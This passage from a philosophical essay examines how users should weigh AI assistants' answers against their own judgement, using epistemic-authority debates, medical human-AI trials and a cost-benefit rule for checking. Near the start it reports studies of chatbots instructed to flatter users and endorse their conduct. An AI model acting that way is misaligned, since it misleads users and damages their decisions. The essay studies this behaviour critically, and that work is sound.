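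Heersmink and colleagues suggest that users may also miss problems because an assistant can seem human. It writes "I", remembers earlier parts of the conversation and produces its reply word by word, as if somebody were typing. Users who begin to treat it as a person may trust it more than its accuracy justifies.

Users also find it hard to notice how a chatbot's agreement affects them. Participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* used two chatbots, one more agreeable than the other. Some noticed that one mostly approved of their ideas while the other warned them about mistakes, but they often attributed the difference to how they had asked their questions. One participant became suspicious and said, "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude", but no participant noticed a case in which the agreeable chatbot had led them to rely on it too much.

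### Do warnings help?

In theory, knowing that a chatbot may be telling them what they want to hear should help users a good deal. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) mathematically models users who follow the rules of probability perfectly. Some of them know the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimate how often it is as the conversation goes on. These users became firmly convinced of something false much less often than users who didn't know, but some still did. They quickly grew sceptical of a very sycophantic chatbot, which suggests that milder flattery is harder to discount.

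Real people may not do as well. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label. Others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said that the chatbot was AI, the second said that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added to the second's warning that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

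The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they didn't reliably make people less convinced that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise and make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that flattery works on others while doubting that it works on them. The warnings also left people feeling just as understood and cared for as before.

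The explicit warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations. This could be chance, but the true effect could be as large as 0.2, which would be a modest benefit. A quarrel has no answer that people can look up, so a warning might work better for a question about a treaty or a tax deadline.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a reminder to verify AI advice, using questions with definite answers. They asked 400 people to solve two logic problems from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two pictures of jars. Participants answered, read advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good, and answered again. For some of them, every piece of advice ended with the reminder.

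On the logic problems, people without the reminder switched to the advice 66% of the time when it was right and 56% when it was wrong. With the reminder, the figures were 71% and 44%. This improvement was only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested several measures, so it may not be dependable. The reminder made no reliable difference to how well people told good advice from bad when they estimated the contents of the jars.

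If it is real, it bears on the puzzle about general warnings. The reminder was identical on good and bad advice, so people couldn't have used it to tell them apart. It may have prompted them to go back over the argument, where they could find the mistake themselves. A general warning could therefore be useful even to someone who has already allowed for the right error rate, as long as she can judge the answer. People can reason through a logic problem again, but they can't recount the chickpeas in a photograph, and Ruth can't work out from first principles whether her medicines interact.

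Some people may even take a warning as a reason for trust. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people, describes a respondent who trusted the AI more because a disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits. The survey is too small to show how common this is, but it does suggest that people are poor judges of how warnings affect them. On a scale from one to five, participants rated a disclaimer's influence on them at 3.26 on average when it appeared in a banner at the top, and at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer.

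### The older dispute about detecting lies

Philosophers had already argued about whether hearers can recognise bad testimony from people. Elizabeth Fricker's local reductionism relies on hearers to monitor speakers for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Graham argues in *Deception detection research* that this rests on a folk theory that liars give themselves away by being nervous. In a survey across 75 countries, about 64% of people said that liars avoid eye contact.

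Experiments don't support the theory. Typically, people watch, hear or read statements, half of them lies, and try to identify the lies. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined 206 studies, with more than 24,000 judges, and found that people were right about 54% of the time. Police officers did no better than students. Fricker objected that failure in a laboratory doesn't show that people fail in ordinary life. Graham replied that the studies included lies told to lovers and lies told by murderers, and that the results barely changed.

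Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, concluded that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. The arithmetic of Iizuka's filter shows why weak monitoring improves accuracy so little. Suppose 95% of what people say is true, and a hearer judges both true and false statements correctly 54% of the time. About 95.7% of the statements she accepts will be true, compared with 95% if she accepted everything. She gains 0.7 of a percentage point in accuracy but rejects 46% of the true statements she hears.

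The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Joseph Shieber on Michaelian's side of this dispute and Dan Sperber on the other. Sperber and his colleagues think people have evolved mechanisms of "epistemic vigilance" that help keep communication reliable. Michaelian, in *The evolution of testimony*, answers that the honesty of speakers explains most of that reliability. If he is right, being bad at catching lies does people little harm because they don't hear very many.

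These studies concern lying, and most of an assistant's errors are not lies, so the 54% figure doesn't apply directly to Ruth. But Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest she won't do much better by studying an assistant's wording. If users are bad at spotting wrong answers, their beliefs will be about as accurate as the assistant's answers, so it matters a great deal whether its developers have made it accurate on the questions users ask.

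Michaelian himself is only moderately pessimistic, because research on how people discover lies outside the laboratory suggests that they have other methods. Ruth has other methods too, such as opening the link, rewording the question or comparing the date with the letter from the tax office. Any of these is more likely to expose a wrong deadline than rereading the answer.

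## Should a more accurate AI replace the user's own judgement?

Ruth had no opinion about the year of the treaty, so she had nothing to give up when she believed the assistant. Now suppose she has bought new shelves for her shop and thinks she can deduct their whole cost from this year's income. Her neighbour did that with a freezer, and shelves seem like an ordinary expense to her. The assistant says she can't and must spread the cost over several years. If the assistant is better than she is at tax questions, she could weigh its answer against her own reasons, or set those reasons aside and believe it.

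### The preemption view

Philosophers called preemptionists recommend setting one's own reasons aside. They borrow the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who developed it for political authority. In one of his examples, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who considers the arguments on both sides and decides. They can't then treat the decision as one more argument to weigh with the others, because they went to the arbitrator to have the matter settled.

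Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief in 2012. *Epistemic Authority*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that on her account an epistemic authority is someone a conscientious person lets "stand in for" her in trying to get the truth about a subject. The fact that an authority believes a claim p is "a reason for me to believe p that replaces my other reasons". Zagzebski allows that an object can also play this role, so her account does not obviously exclude machines.

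Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, divides this into two demands. The layperson should adopt the authority's view and degree of confidence, and she should base her belief only on the fact that the authority holds it. Zagzebski says that replacing reasons is different from ignoring them, so Ruth doesn't have to forget about her neighbour's freezer, but she does have to stop basing her belief on it.

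The view has limits. An authority on viruses is not necessarily an authority on plumbing, and a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills stops being an authority for that patient. An authority must also be substantially better than the layperson. Jäger thinks a source that is right 80% of the time would not normally count as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

### The track-record argument in numbers

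The main argument for preemption is that it makes people right more often. Raz reasoned that if he always follows a better judge, he will make mistakes only as often as that judge does, and that he can't do as well if he follows the judge only sometimes.

Suppose Ruth and an assistant each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about tax. Ruth gets 70% of them right. Their errors are independent, meaning the assistant is no more likely to be wrong on the questions she gets wrong than on the ones she gets right. The table shows the expected results for a good assistant and a poor one.

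| | Assistant right 95% of the time | Assistant right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 665 | 420 |
| Only the assistant right | 285 | 180 |
| Only Ruth right | 35 | 280 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 120 |

Ruth and the good assistant disagree on 320 questions, and the assistant is right on 285 of those, or about 89%. She and the poor assistant disagree on 460, and it is right on only 180, or about 39%. If *a* is the assistant's accuracy and *u* is the user's, the assistant's share of the disagreements is

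*a*(1 − *u*) / (*a*(1 − *u*) + *u*(1 − *a*)).

The argument therefore supports following the assistant only where it is more accurate than the user. An assistant that is right 95% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time about local taxes, and a user needs to see its track record on local taxes to know how accurate it is there.

On a yes-or-no question, exactly one side of a disagreement is right, so the more accurate side must be right in most disagreements, even if the two sides' errors aren't independent. The good assistant is right in 86% of its disagreements with Ruth if the two never make the same mistake, and in more if they sometimes do. If a question has many possible answers, as with the year of a treaty, both sides can be wrong when they disagree. The assistant will then be right in a smaller share of the disagreements, but still more often than Ruth.

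Following the good assistant every time gives Ruth 950 right answers. If she tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, she would get 825. To do better than 950, she has to override the assistant selectively, which is hard because when they disagree, it is right 285 times and wrong only 35 times. She must be more than eight times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. Even if she correctly overrides 21 of the 35 wrong answers, she ends up with 942 right answers if she also overrides 29 of the 285 right ones, eight fewer than if she had always followed the assistant.

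### What the user's own opinion still adds

The same table also gives a reason to reject the strict version of preemption. When Ruth and the good assistant agree, they are right on 665 of 680 questions, or about 98%. When they disagree, the assistant is right 89% of the time. If Ruth discarded her own opinion, she could rely only on the assistant's overall record, and would be 95% confident in its answer in both cases. She would be slightly too doubtful when they agree and too confident when they disagree.

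Jäger reports that Katherine Dormandy uses probability theory to make a similar point. If a layperson has a good reason for a belief and then learns that an authority shares it, the two reasons together can support the belief better than the authority's word alone. Preemptionists answer that this risks counting the same reason twice, since the authority has probably already considered it. If Ruth and the assistant both rely on the same page of a tax guide, their agreement shows little more than that both read it correctly.

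Jäger thinks it is far from clear how to spell out this objection, because learning that an authority accepts one's reason is itself new information. That seems logically right, but people do double-count evidence in practice. In 2023, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and his colleagues reported that radiologists who read chest X-rays with the help of an AI system's predictions treated those predictions and their own impressions as independent, although both came largely from the same image. The radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own views, and on average the help did not make them more accurate.

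So if the assistant is good at tax, the track-record argument shows that Ruth should accept its answer about the shelves, but not that she should ignore her own opinion when deciding how sure to be.

### Can an AI be an authority?

Zagzebski's principle refers to what an authority believes, but an AI assistant may have no beliefs. Rico Hauswald, who wrote about artificial epistemic authorities in 2025, avoids this difficulty by changing the definition of an authority. He observes that people already defer to things that don't testify or have beliefs, and concludes that an authority doesn't need to have beliefs. In Bell's summary, Hauswald counts something as an epistemic authority if it indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that a person ought to adopt the attitude it suggests.

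Bell objects that this includes too much. A tree's rings are such strong evidence of its age that anyone who can count them should believe the result, but it would be odd to call the tree an authority. Jäger's own definition would exclude the tree, because it requires an authority to be able and prepared to help the layperson reach her goals. An assistant is certainly able to help, but it is less clear whether a machine can be "prepared" to.

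Others deny that AI can be an authority at all. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models can't be epistemic authorities if they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) opposes the idea that people could be obliged to rely on a highly accurate AI because of its expertise, and denies that such systems can have genuine expertise.

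These objections may settle who should be called an "authority", but they don't change the figures in the table. If the assistant is right in 89% of its disagreements with Ruth, she will form more true beliefs by following it, even if nobody can hold it responsible for the other 11%. Hauswald's definition also doesn't commit him to preemption, and Jäger lists him among the philosophers who think preemption is never the right response, even to a human authority.

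### Lange's case against preemption

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems may be epistemic authorities but argues that their outputs should not replace the user's own reasons. He takes three standard objections to preemption and argues that each is stronger against AI:

- **Authorities miss things.** A layperson sometimes has a relevant reason that the authority hasn't considered. An AI's impressive record may lead users to assume that it has already taken everything into account.
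- **People can be stuck with bad authorities.** Someone raised among extremists will pick extremists as her authorities, and preemption gives her no way out. AI systems can also shape what users see without their noticing, and Lange thinks they lack the hesitation and visible slips that give unreliable people away.
- **Good reasons are lost.** A doctor who drops her own medical reasoning for the verdict of an opaque system no longer has any grounds that she understands.

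Lange's descriptions fit a program that labels X-rays better than they fit an assistant, which can explain its answer, contradict itself or decline to reply. The explanation may not describe how the assistant reached the answer, but Ruth can still read it and judge whether the tax rule it mentions covers shelves. The extremist problem also weakens if an authority must really be more accurate, as Jäger requires. People would then be choosing false authorities, which is a serious practical problem but not one that preemption creates.

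Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which the AI's output is one reason among others, often a very strong one. He turns it into a rule for users. They should defer to an AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

1. Domain mismatch: the question falls outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. Evidence of unreliability: the system shows systematic bias or keeps making errors.
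3. Conflict: a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. New evidence: the user has a reason of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The rule is closer to preemption than Lange's description suggests. Preemptionists already hold that authority is limited to a domain and depends on reliability. Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemption, also allows laypeople to reject a supposed authority's claim because other authorities disagree. Only the fourth condition lets a user weigh her own reasons about the subject against those of an authority whose standing is not in doubt. When none of the four conditions holds, Ruth defers, as a preemptionist would tell her to.

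Lange concludes that few current AI systems will easily qualify as authorities, because they would need sustained accuracy in a domain, continuing reliability checks and some way for users to notice errors or failures. He thinks well-tested medical imaging systems come close. A general assistant would have to qualify separately in each domain.

### Do users know when they are the exception?

A story that Jäger takes from the philosopher Józef Bocheński illustrates the case for the fourth condition. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and set off without giving reasons. Bocheński eventually did as he was told. But he may have noticed something in his calculations that the instructor hadn't thought of, and if so, a rule that made him discard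 it could have left him worse off.

Preemptionists have tried to allow for such cases. Grundmann and Jan Constantin imagine an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson who looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. They say she need not defer, because she now has a method at least as good as the astronomer's, which takes the matter out of the astronomer's domain. Jäger replies that if she looked up and did see the comet, the astronomer would lose authority over the matter in the same way, even though she had just confirmed the prediction.

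The preemptionist's better reply is that exceptions exist but people are bad at recognising them. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1950s, when Paul Meehl compared clinical judgement with statistical formulas. Meehl granted that if a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, somebody who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But people think they have found such exceptions too often. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust described a study of how well clinicians could identify progressive brain damage from patients' test results. A formula was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% on their own and in 75% when they also had the formula's result, so they would have done better by copying it.

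This reply supports a strong presumption in favour of the more accurate source, but with exceptions, because some broken legs are easy to recognise. Several philosophers have looked for a position in between. Jennifer Lackey argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that people should neither always replace their reasons nor always add to them. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower preemption thesis that permits disagreement with an authority only in limited cases. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* objects that some of these weaker versions can't explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority.

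Users can fairly easily tell which of their reasons an assistant may have missed. It can't account for a fact about Ruth's shop if she never mentioned it and the assistant had no other way to find it. But it has very probably encountered the general argument that shelves are an ordinary expense. So Ruth has good reason to question the answer if she forgot to say that the shelves are second-hand and cost very little, but little reason if she merely finds the rule surprising.

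Even then, she does not have to decide the question herself. Lange suggests giving the AI the missing reason and asking it for a new assessment, which uses her information without relying on her ability to weigh it. She should state the fact without saying which answer she hopes for.

### Do people improve on the AI's answers?

If users were good at spotting when a more accurate AI is wrong, people working with the AI would do better than the AI alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

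Vaccaro and her colleagues found that people working with an AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. People who know a subject well are probably also better at judging when to overrule a machine, but the users with most reason to consult an assistant are those who know less than it does.

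Most of those experiments used older and narrower systems than today's assistants. The most informative trials with language models have since come from medicine. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Evidently, many of the doctors had access to a better answer and didn't use it.

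Later trials found larger benefits for doctors. In 2025 Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on decisions about how to treat patients, which depend more on judgement than diagnosis does. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. In another trial that year, Selin Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians and an AI system assess a case independently, after which the system set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they gave their opinion first and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first. The AI alone scored 90%, but the study was too small to show that it was really better than the clinicians who used it.

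None of these trials found that doctors using AI clearly outperformed the AI alone. But doctors may still do better in some cases, and a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues suggests which ones. Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI scored 71% with GPT-4o, compared with 43% for doctors without GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone scored about 11 points higher than the doctors who used it. Yet those doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases, which tended to contain warning signs or contextual details that changed the diagnosis. This partly supports Lange's fourth condition, though the doctors as a group must have lost more in the other cases than they gained in these.

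The same research group also tested what happens when the AI is wrong. They gave 44 trained doctors six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, and for half of the doctors they put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. The doctors who were given the errors averaged 73%, and the others averaged 85%. The doctors were free to reject the bad advice and had learned on the course to evaluate AI output critically, but many evidently followed it.

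All these trials used written cases in which somebody had already gathered the relevant facts, which favours the AI. But the models have improved greatly since 2025. If doctors' unaided accuracy has stayed about the same, a current model will be right in a larger share of their disagreements, and overruling it will reduce accuracy more.

The Swedish MASAI trial, the largest of people and AI working together, avoids the problem by dividing the work in advance. Its full results, which appeared in January 2026, cover about 106,000 women who had breast screening. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan as usual. For the other half, an AI system marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. The trial had no group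 that relied on AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed. But it shows that a well-designed division of labour can beat experts working without AI in real patients, not only in written cases.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Lange argues that his view protects expertise, because users who must watch for exceptions will stay in practice. He thinks preemption could reduce a specialist to passing on the machine's decisions. He offers no measurements, but other researchers have begun to collect some.

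The best-known study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. One would expect such a fall if the doctors had come to depend on the system to point out growths. But the study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

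Experiments on learners can rule out such explanations. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without one, but scored 17% lower than them on a later exam that everyone took without a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. In an experiment at Anthropic in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who worked with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to supervise an AI that writes it.

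These learners were failing to gain a skill, whereas the Polish doctors may have been losing one they had. None of the studies lasted long enough to show whether the effect grows, levels off or disappears with a little practice. They also don't show that following Lange's view would prevent it, because the Polish doctors were still examining each bowel themselves and could disagree with the system, which is roughly what his view requires.

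A preemptionist can also value skill. Ruth will stay better at tax if she works out her own answer, but that isn't evidence about whether she can deduct the shelves. She could write down her answer before asking the assistant, compare it with the assistant's, and still believe the assistant when they differ. The effort is more worthwhile for an accountant or a pharmacist, whose clients depend on her noticing mistakes, than for a shopkeeper who never knew much tax law and has little skill to lose.

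The disagreement formula shows why the loss is easy to overlook. If Ruth's own accuracy slips from 70% to 60%, the good assistant becomes right in 93% of their disagreements instead of 89%, so deferring to it looks even more sensible. The harm appears only if the assistant gets worse. Suppose an update cuts its accuracy on tax to 60%. If Ruth were still right 70% of the time, she would be right in 61% of their disagreements and might begin to notice the change. If her accuracy had slipped to 60%, she would be right in only half of them.

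## When must a user still check, and what counts as a check?

People who tell Ruth to "always check" her assistant's answers may mean that she isn't justified in believing an answer until she has checked it, or that she ought to check it even if she is already justified.

A person can be justified in believing something and still have a duty to check it. Woodard's *Why Double-Check?* discusses Jessica Brown's example of a surgeon who has read her notes and knows that the patient's left kidney is the one to remove. Brown thinks the surgeon must still look at the chart again before operating, although there is nothing wrong with her belief. Lacking a good reason to believe something doesn't always create a duty to check it either. If an anonymous account posts a rumour about an actor, Ruth has no good reason to believe it, but she doesn't have to investigate it, because she can simply not believe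 it.

### Where a duty to check could come from

In 1877, the mathematician William Clifford made the best-known case for a duty to believe carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) retells his story of a shipowner who suspects that his ship is unsound. Repairs would be expensive, so he pushes his worries aside, sincerely convinces himself that the ship is safe and sells tickets for an Atlantic crossing. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence.

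This principle doesn't require Ruth to check answers herself, because testimony can be sufficient evidence. A shipowner who believed a competent surveyor's report would have satisfied the principle. But Clifford also thought that people must gather evidence, and he feared that carelessness about small matters would lower their standards in important ones. Perhaps a user who never opens a link when she asks about homework won't think of opening one when she asks about her medicines. But it is just as likely that someone who checks every trivial answer will be tired of checking when an answer matters.

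William James replied in 1896 that people may sometimes believe without sufficient evidence, but only when the choice is momentous, they can't avoid it, and the evidence can't settle it. Ruth's question about her medicines is momentous, but a pharmacist could settle it, so she can't use James's argument to justify not asking one.

In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) rejects a general right to trust any speaker as "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". In her view, hearers must keep assessing the speaker, using their background knowledge and watching for signs of untrustworthiness, but they don't have to look anything up. A hearer who confirms a treaty's date in an encyclopedia no longer depends on the speaker's word for it.

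If Michaelian is right that watching for such signs achieves little, Ruth has to meet Fricker's requirement mostly with background knowledge, such as the fact that, unlike famous dates, local deadlines change.

Other philosophers study the norms of inquiry, such as when to open a question and when to stop investigating it. Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, imagines someone who turns off the stove and then can't stop checking it. She looks at the dial twice, feels the burner and asks a neighbour to look, then asks a friend in case the neighbour is untrustworthy. Each new test gives her a little more evidence, but Friedman thinks this person is making an epistemic mistake, not only wasting time. On this view, anyone genuinely inquiring into a question suspends judgement about it, and at some point the evidence that the stove is off becomes too good for suspending judgement to be reasonable.

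Friedman allows people to double-check what they know. Woodard goes further and argues that they can keep their knowledge while they check. Alysha and Brad are taking a maths exam, and both know the answers to many of the questions. Alysha has prepared better, so she finishes early and goes over her work. If checking meant giving up her knowledge, she would know less while she checked than Brad, who has no time to check. Woodard thinks Alysha is checking for something beyond knowledge, such as certainty, or a belief that will stand up better to later doubts. So it is reasonable for Ruth to check a date she already knows, but she isn't obliged to.

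In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, Palmira defends a duty to double-check some of our beliefs. Andrea works out in her head that her dinner will cost $45. A trustworthy source then tells her that she has taken a pill that very probably makes her arithmetic unreliable without her noticing. In fact the pill hasn't worked, and her sum is right. Palmira argues that she ought to double-check it anyway, and that this duty conflicts with simply keeping her belief. Ruth would be in a similar position if she learned that her assistant often misread dates on council websites. But for most of her everyday questions she has no such evidence that the assistant is unreliable, so Palmira's principle doesn't apply.

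### Do high stakes change the belief or only the action?

Suppose Ruth first asks about the two medicines because the question came up in a quiz. The next day she has a headache and is about to take them. Her evidence hasn't changed, but she clearly has more reason to check. Philosophers disagree about whether she is also less justified in believing the answer.

According to interest-relative theories, she may have. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath hold that a person knows something only if it is rational for her to act as if it were true, and in 2002 they defended a similar condition on justification. Woodard applies their test to a man called LeBron, who believes that the train to Manhattan leaves from platform A, though it may have moved to platform B. Catching the wrong train would be a minor nuisance, but asking somebody would be an even smaller one, so he prefers to ask. If he took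 it for granted that the train was at platform A, he would see no point in asking. Since that assumption changes what he should do, he doesn't know, by their test, that the train is there.

This would explain why it sounds odd to say, "I know they're safe together, but I'd better check before I take them." Woodard replies that the oddness disappears if the speaker adds "just to be certain". On the opposing view, justification depends on the evidence, and the stakes affect only how much evidence a person needs before she acts. The surgeon, for example, seems to know which kidney to remove and yet has to check. *Inquiry*, a chapter that defends an interest-relative theory, treats such cases as a serious objection. Its author used to think that a defender of the theory had to deny either that these people know or that they should check, but now accepts that neither answer worked very well.

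Critics also complain that interest-relative theories make knowledge unstable. Ruth could know during the quiz that the medicines are safe together, and stop knowing it when her headache starts. Whether someone passes the test even depends on how easy it is to check. If LeBron had to walk a mile to ask about the platform, he would do better to get on the train, so he would pass the test without having learned anything more about the platform.

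Melchior's *Précis on Knowing and Checking* (2022) offers a psychological explanation for some of these puzzles. When people set out to check something, they tend to think they don't know it if their method would have given the same result even if they were wrong. High stakes make people want to check, so they may think they have lost their knowledge when they have only started to ask harder questions about it. Melchior's principle is neutral about whether such impressions are correct. Since Melchior doesn't think knowledge requires checking, *Checking and the Argument from Inquiry* looks for an explanation of this tendency in the connection between checking and inquiry.

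The view that stakes affect only action seems better for users of AI assistants, because Ruth can then keep one estimate of how likely an answer is to be right and use it for every purpose. On both views, she should check before she takes the medicines. The views could differ on what she may say to others. If knowledge depended on her own stakes, she could truthfully tell a customer after the quiz that she knew the medicines were safe together, and the customer might take them as a result. Whichever view is right, she should say that she got the answer from an assistant and hasn't checked it.

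### Trusting without questioning

Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust that consists partly in not checking. On this account, trusting a source in a certain domain means having "an attitude of not questioning" what it delivers there. A person with this attitude is disposed to accept what the source delivers and to turn aside questions about whether to accept it. An experienced climber trusts her rope in this sense, relying on it without thinking about it. A beginner may rely on the same rope without trusting it, worrying about it all the way up.

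People need this attitude because they can't attend to everything. An article in the New Statesman (2021) gives the example of a phone owner who goes to a noon meeting simply because the phone's calendar lists it. Nguyen describes losing such trust. After another car hit his head-on, he relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of them, but he could no longer stop being suspicious of them.

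The same limits on attention count against a duty to check everything. If Ruth had to confirm every answer in a reference book, she might as well start with the book. At 20 questions a day and three minutes a check, she would spend an hour a day checking, and testimony would be nearly useless to her. She can't check everything, but she still has to decide which answers to check.

Nguyen's account is mainly about what trust is and doesn't settle when a source deserves it, but it shows how Ruth can trust a source she knows to be fallible. Nguyen imagines Esi, a researcher who studies the failures of human memory and accepts that her own is fallible. She still trusts her memory as long as she doesn't question particular memories, such as what she had for breakfast. In the same way, Ruth can know that assistants make mistakes and still accept their answers about famous dates without question.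 She can also limit her trust to those dates and question everything her assistant tells her about medicines.

*Caveat Usor*, a short paper that applies Nguyen's account to AI, adds that trust should always come with vigilance, a disposition to suspend trust when signs of unreliability appear. Vigilance doesn't include actively searching for such signs, which would be incompatible with trusting. But many wrong answers show no sign of being wrong. A user could make up for this by checking a few answers chosen at random. Like Esi, she would be studying the source in general, and could go on accepting the answers she hadn't picked.

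### When is a check worth its cost?

A simple rule can help Ruth choose. Let *e* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would catch the error, *L* the loss if she acts on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. She should check when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the loss she can expect to avoid by checking. The table shows the rule applied to her three questions, with her time valued at £15 an hour. All the figures are illustrative.

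| Question | Chance of error | Chance the check catches it | Loss from an error | Expected saving | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the treaty | 2% | 95% | £5 | £0.10 | £0.50 (two minutes) |
| Tax deadline | 5% | 95% | £200 | £9.50 | £0.75 (three minutes) |
| Medicines | 1% | 90% | £20,000 | £180 | £2.50 (ten minutes) |

The treaty isn't worth checking for one piece of homework, but the deadline is worth checking unless the assistant's error rate on deadlines is below about 0.4%, which is much lower than the rate assumed in the table. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, Ruth would need more than 750 checked answers without a mistake, so it is far easier to look up the deadline.

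A ten-minute call to a pharmacist about the medicines is worthwhile unless the chance that the assistant is wrong is below about one in 7,000. The £20,000 figure is an average, since most wrong answers would do little harm but a few could put her in hospital. The 1% error rate applies only if she gave the assistant her doses and medical history, which she didn't.

Under the rule, whether Ruth should check depends on the answer she received as well as the question. Suppose the assistant had told her not to combine the medicines. If that were wrong, she would put up with a headache for no reason, which she might pay £10 to avoid. A check would save her about 9p on average, so it wouldn't be worth the call. This assumes she would leave out the supermarket medicine. If she were thinking of stopping the one her doctor prescribed, a mistake could be serious.

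### What the rule leaves out

Clifford's shipowner might have passed this test. He had insurance, so a sunken ship would have cost him little, and repairs were expensive. The test gives the right result only if *L* includes the losses of everyone the mistake could harm. Even that may not be enough, because passengers can object to someone risking their lives despite good odds. Ruth has a stronger duty to check the answer about the medicines if she passes it on to a customer than if she risks only her own health.

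The rule also goes wrong when many people receive the same mistake. Suppose a million people ask the assistant about the treaty, and each has the same figures as Ruth. None of them has a good enough reason to check. But if the assistant gives them all the same year, a single check costing 50p could correct a mistake for everybody and would save £95,000 on average. No single user would receive that whole saving, so the developer should test the common questions and correct the answers for all users. A user who finds a mistake can still help by reporting it.

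Ruth also has to estimate *e* and *d* herself, and she may be badly wrong about both. Each check adds to her record and improves her later estimates, a benefit the formula doesn't include. She may therefore have reason to check a few treaties that wouldn't be worth checking by the formula alone.

Checking against a bad source can introduce errors. Suppose an assistant gets 99% of treaty dates right, and Ruth checks them against a website that gets 95% right. If she switches to the website's date whenever the two disagree, she will make more mistakes than if she had not checked. She should consult a better source when they disagree.

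### Answers that mix domains

Ruth can rely on the assistant's low error rate for famous dates only if her question is about a famous date, and she may misjudge this. Suppose the assistant gets 1% of famous dates wrong and 20% of obscure ones. If 5% of the dates she thinks are famous are really obscure, the error rate across all the dates she thinks are famous is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%. That is nearly double the rate for dates that really are famous, and about half of the errors come from the 5% she misjudged.

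One answer can also draw on several domains. If Ruth asks how to hire her first employee, the assistant might make eight general points, about contracts and record-keeping for example, and then state this year's earnings threshold and the local deadline for registering. Suppose each general point is 99% likely to be right and each of the other two claims is 80% likely to be. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten claims are right is

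0.99⁸ × 0.80² ≈ 0.59.

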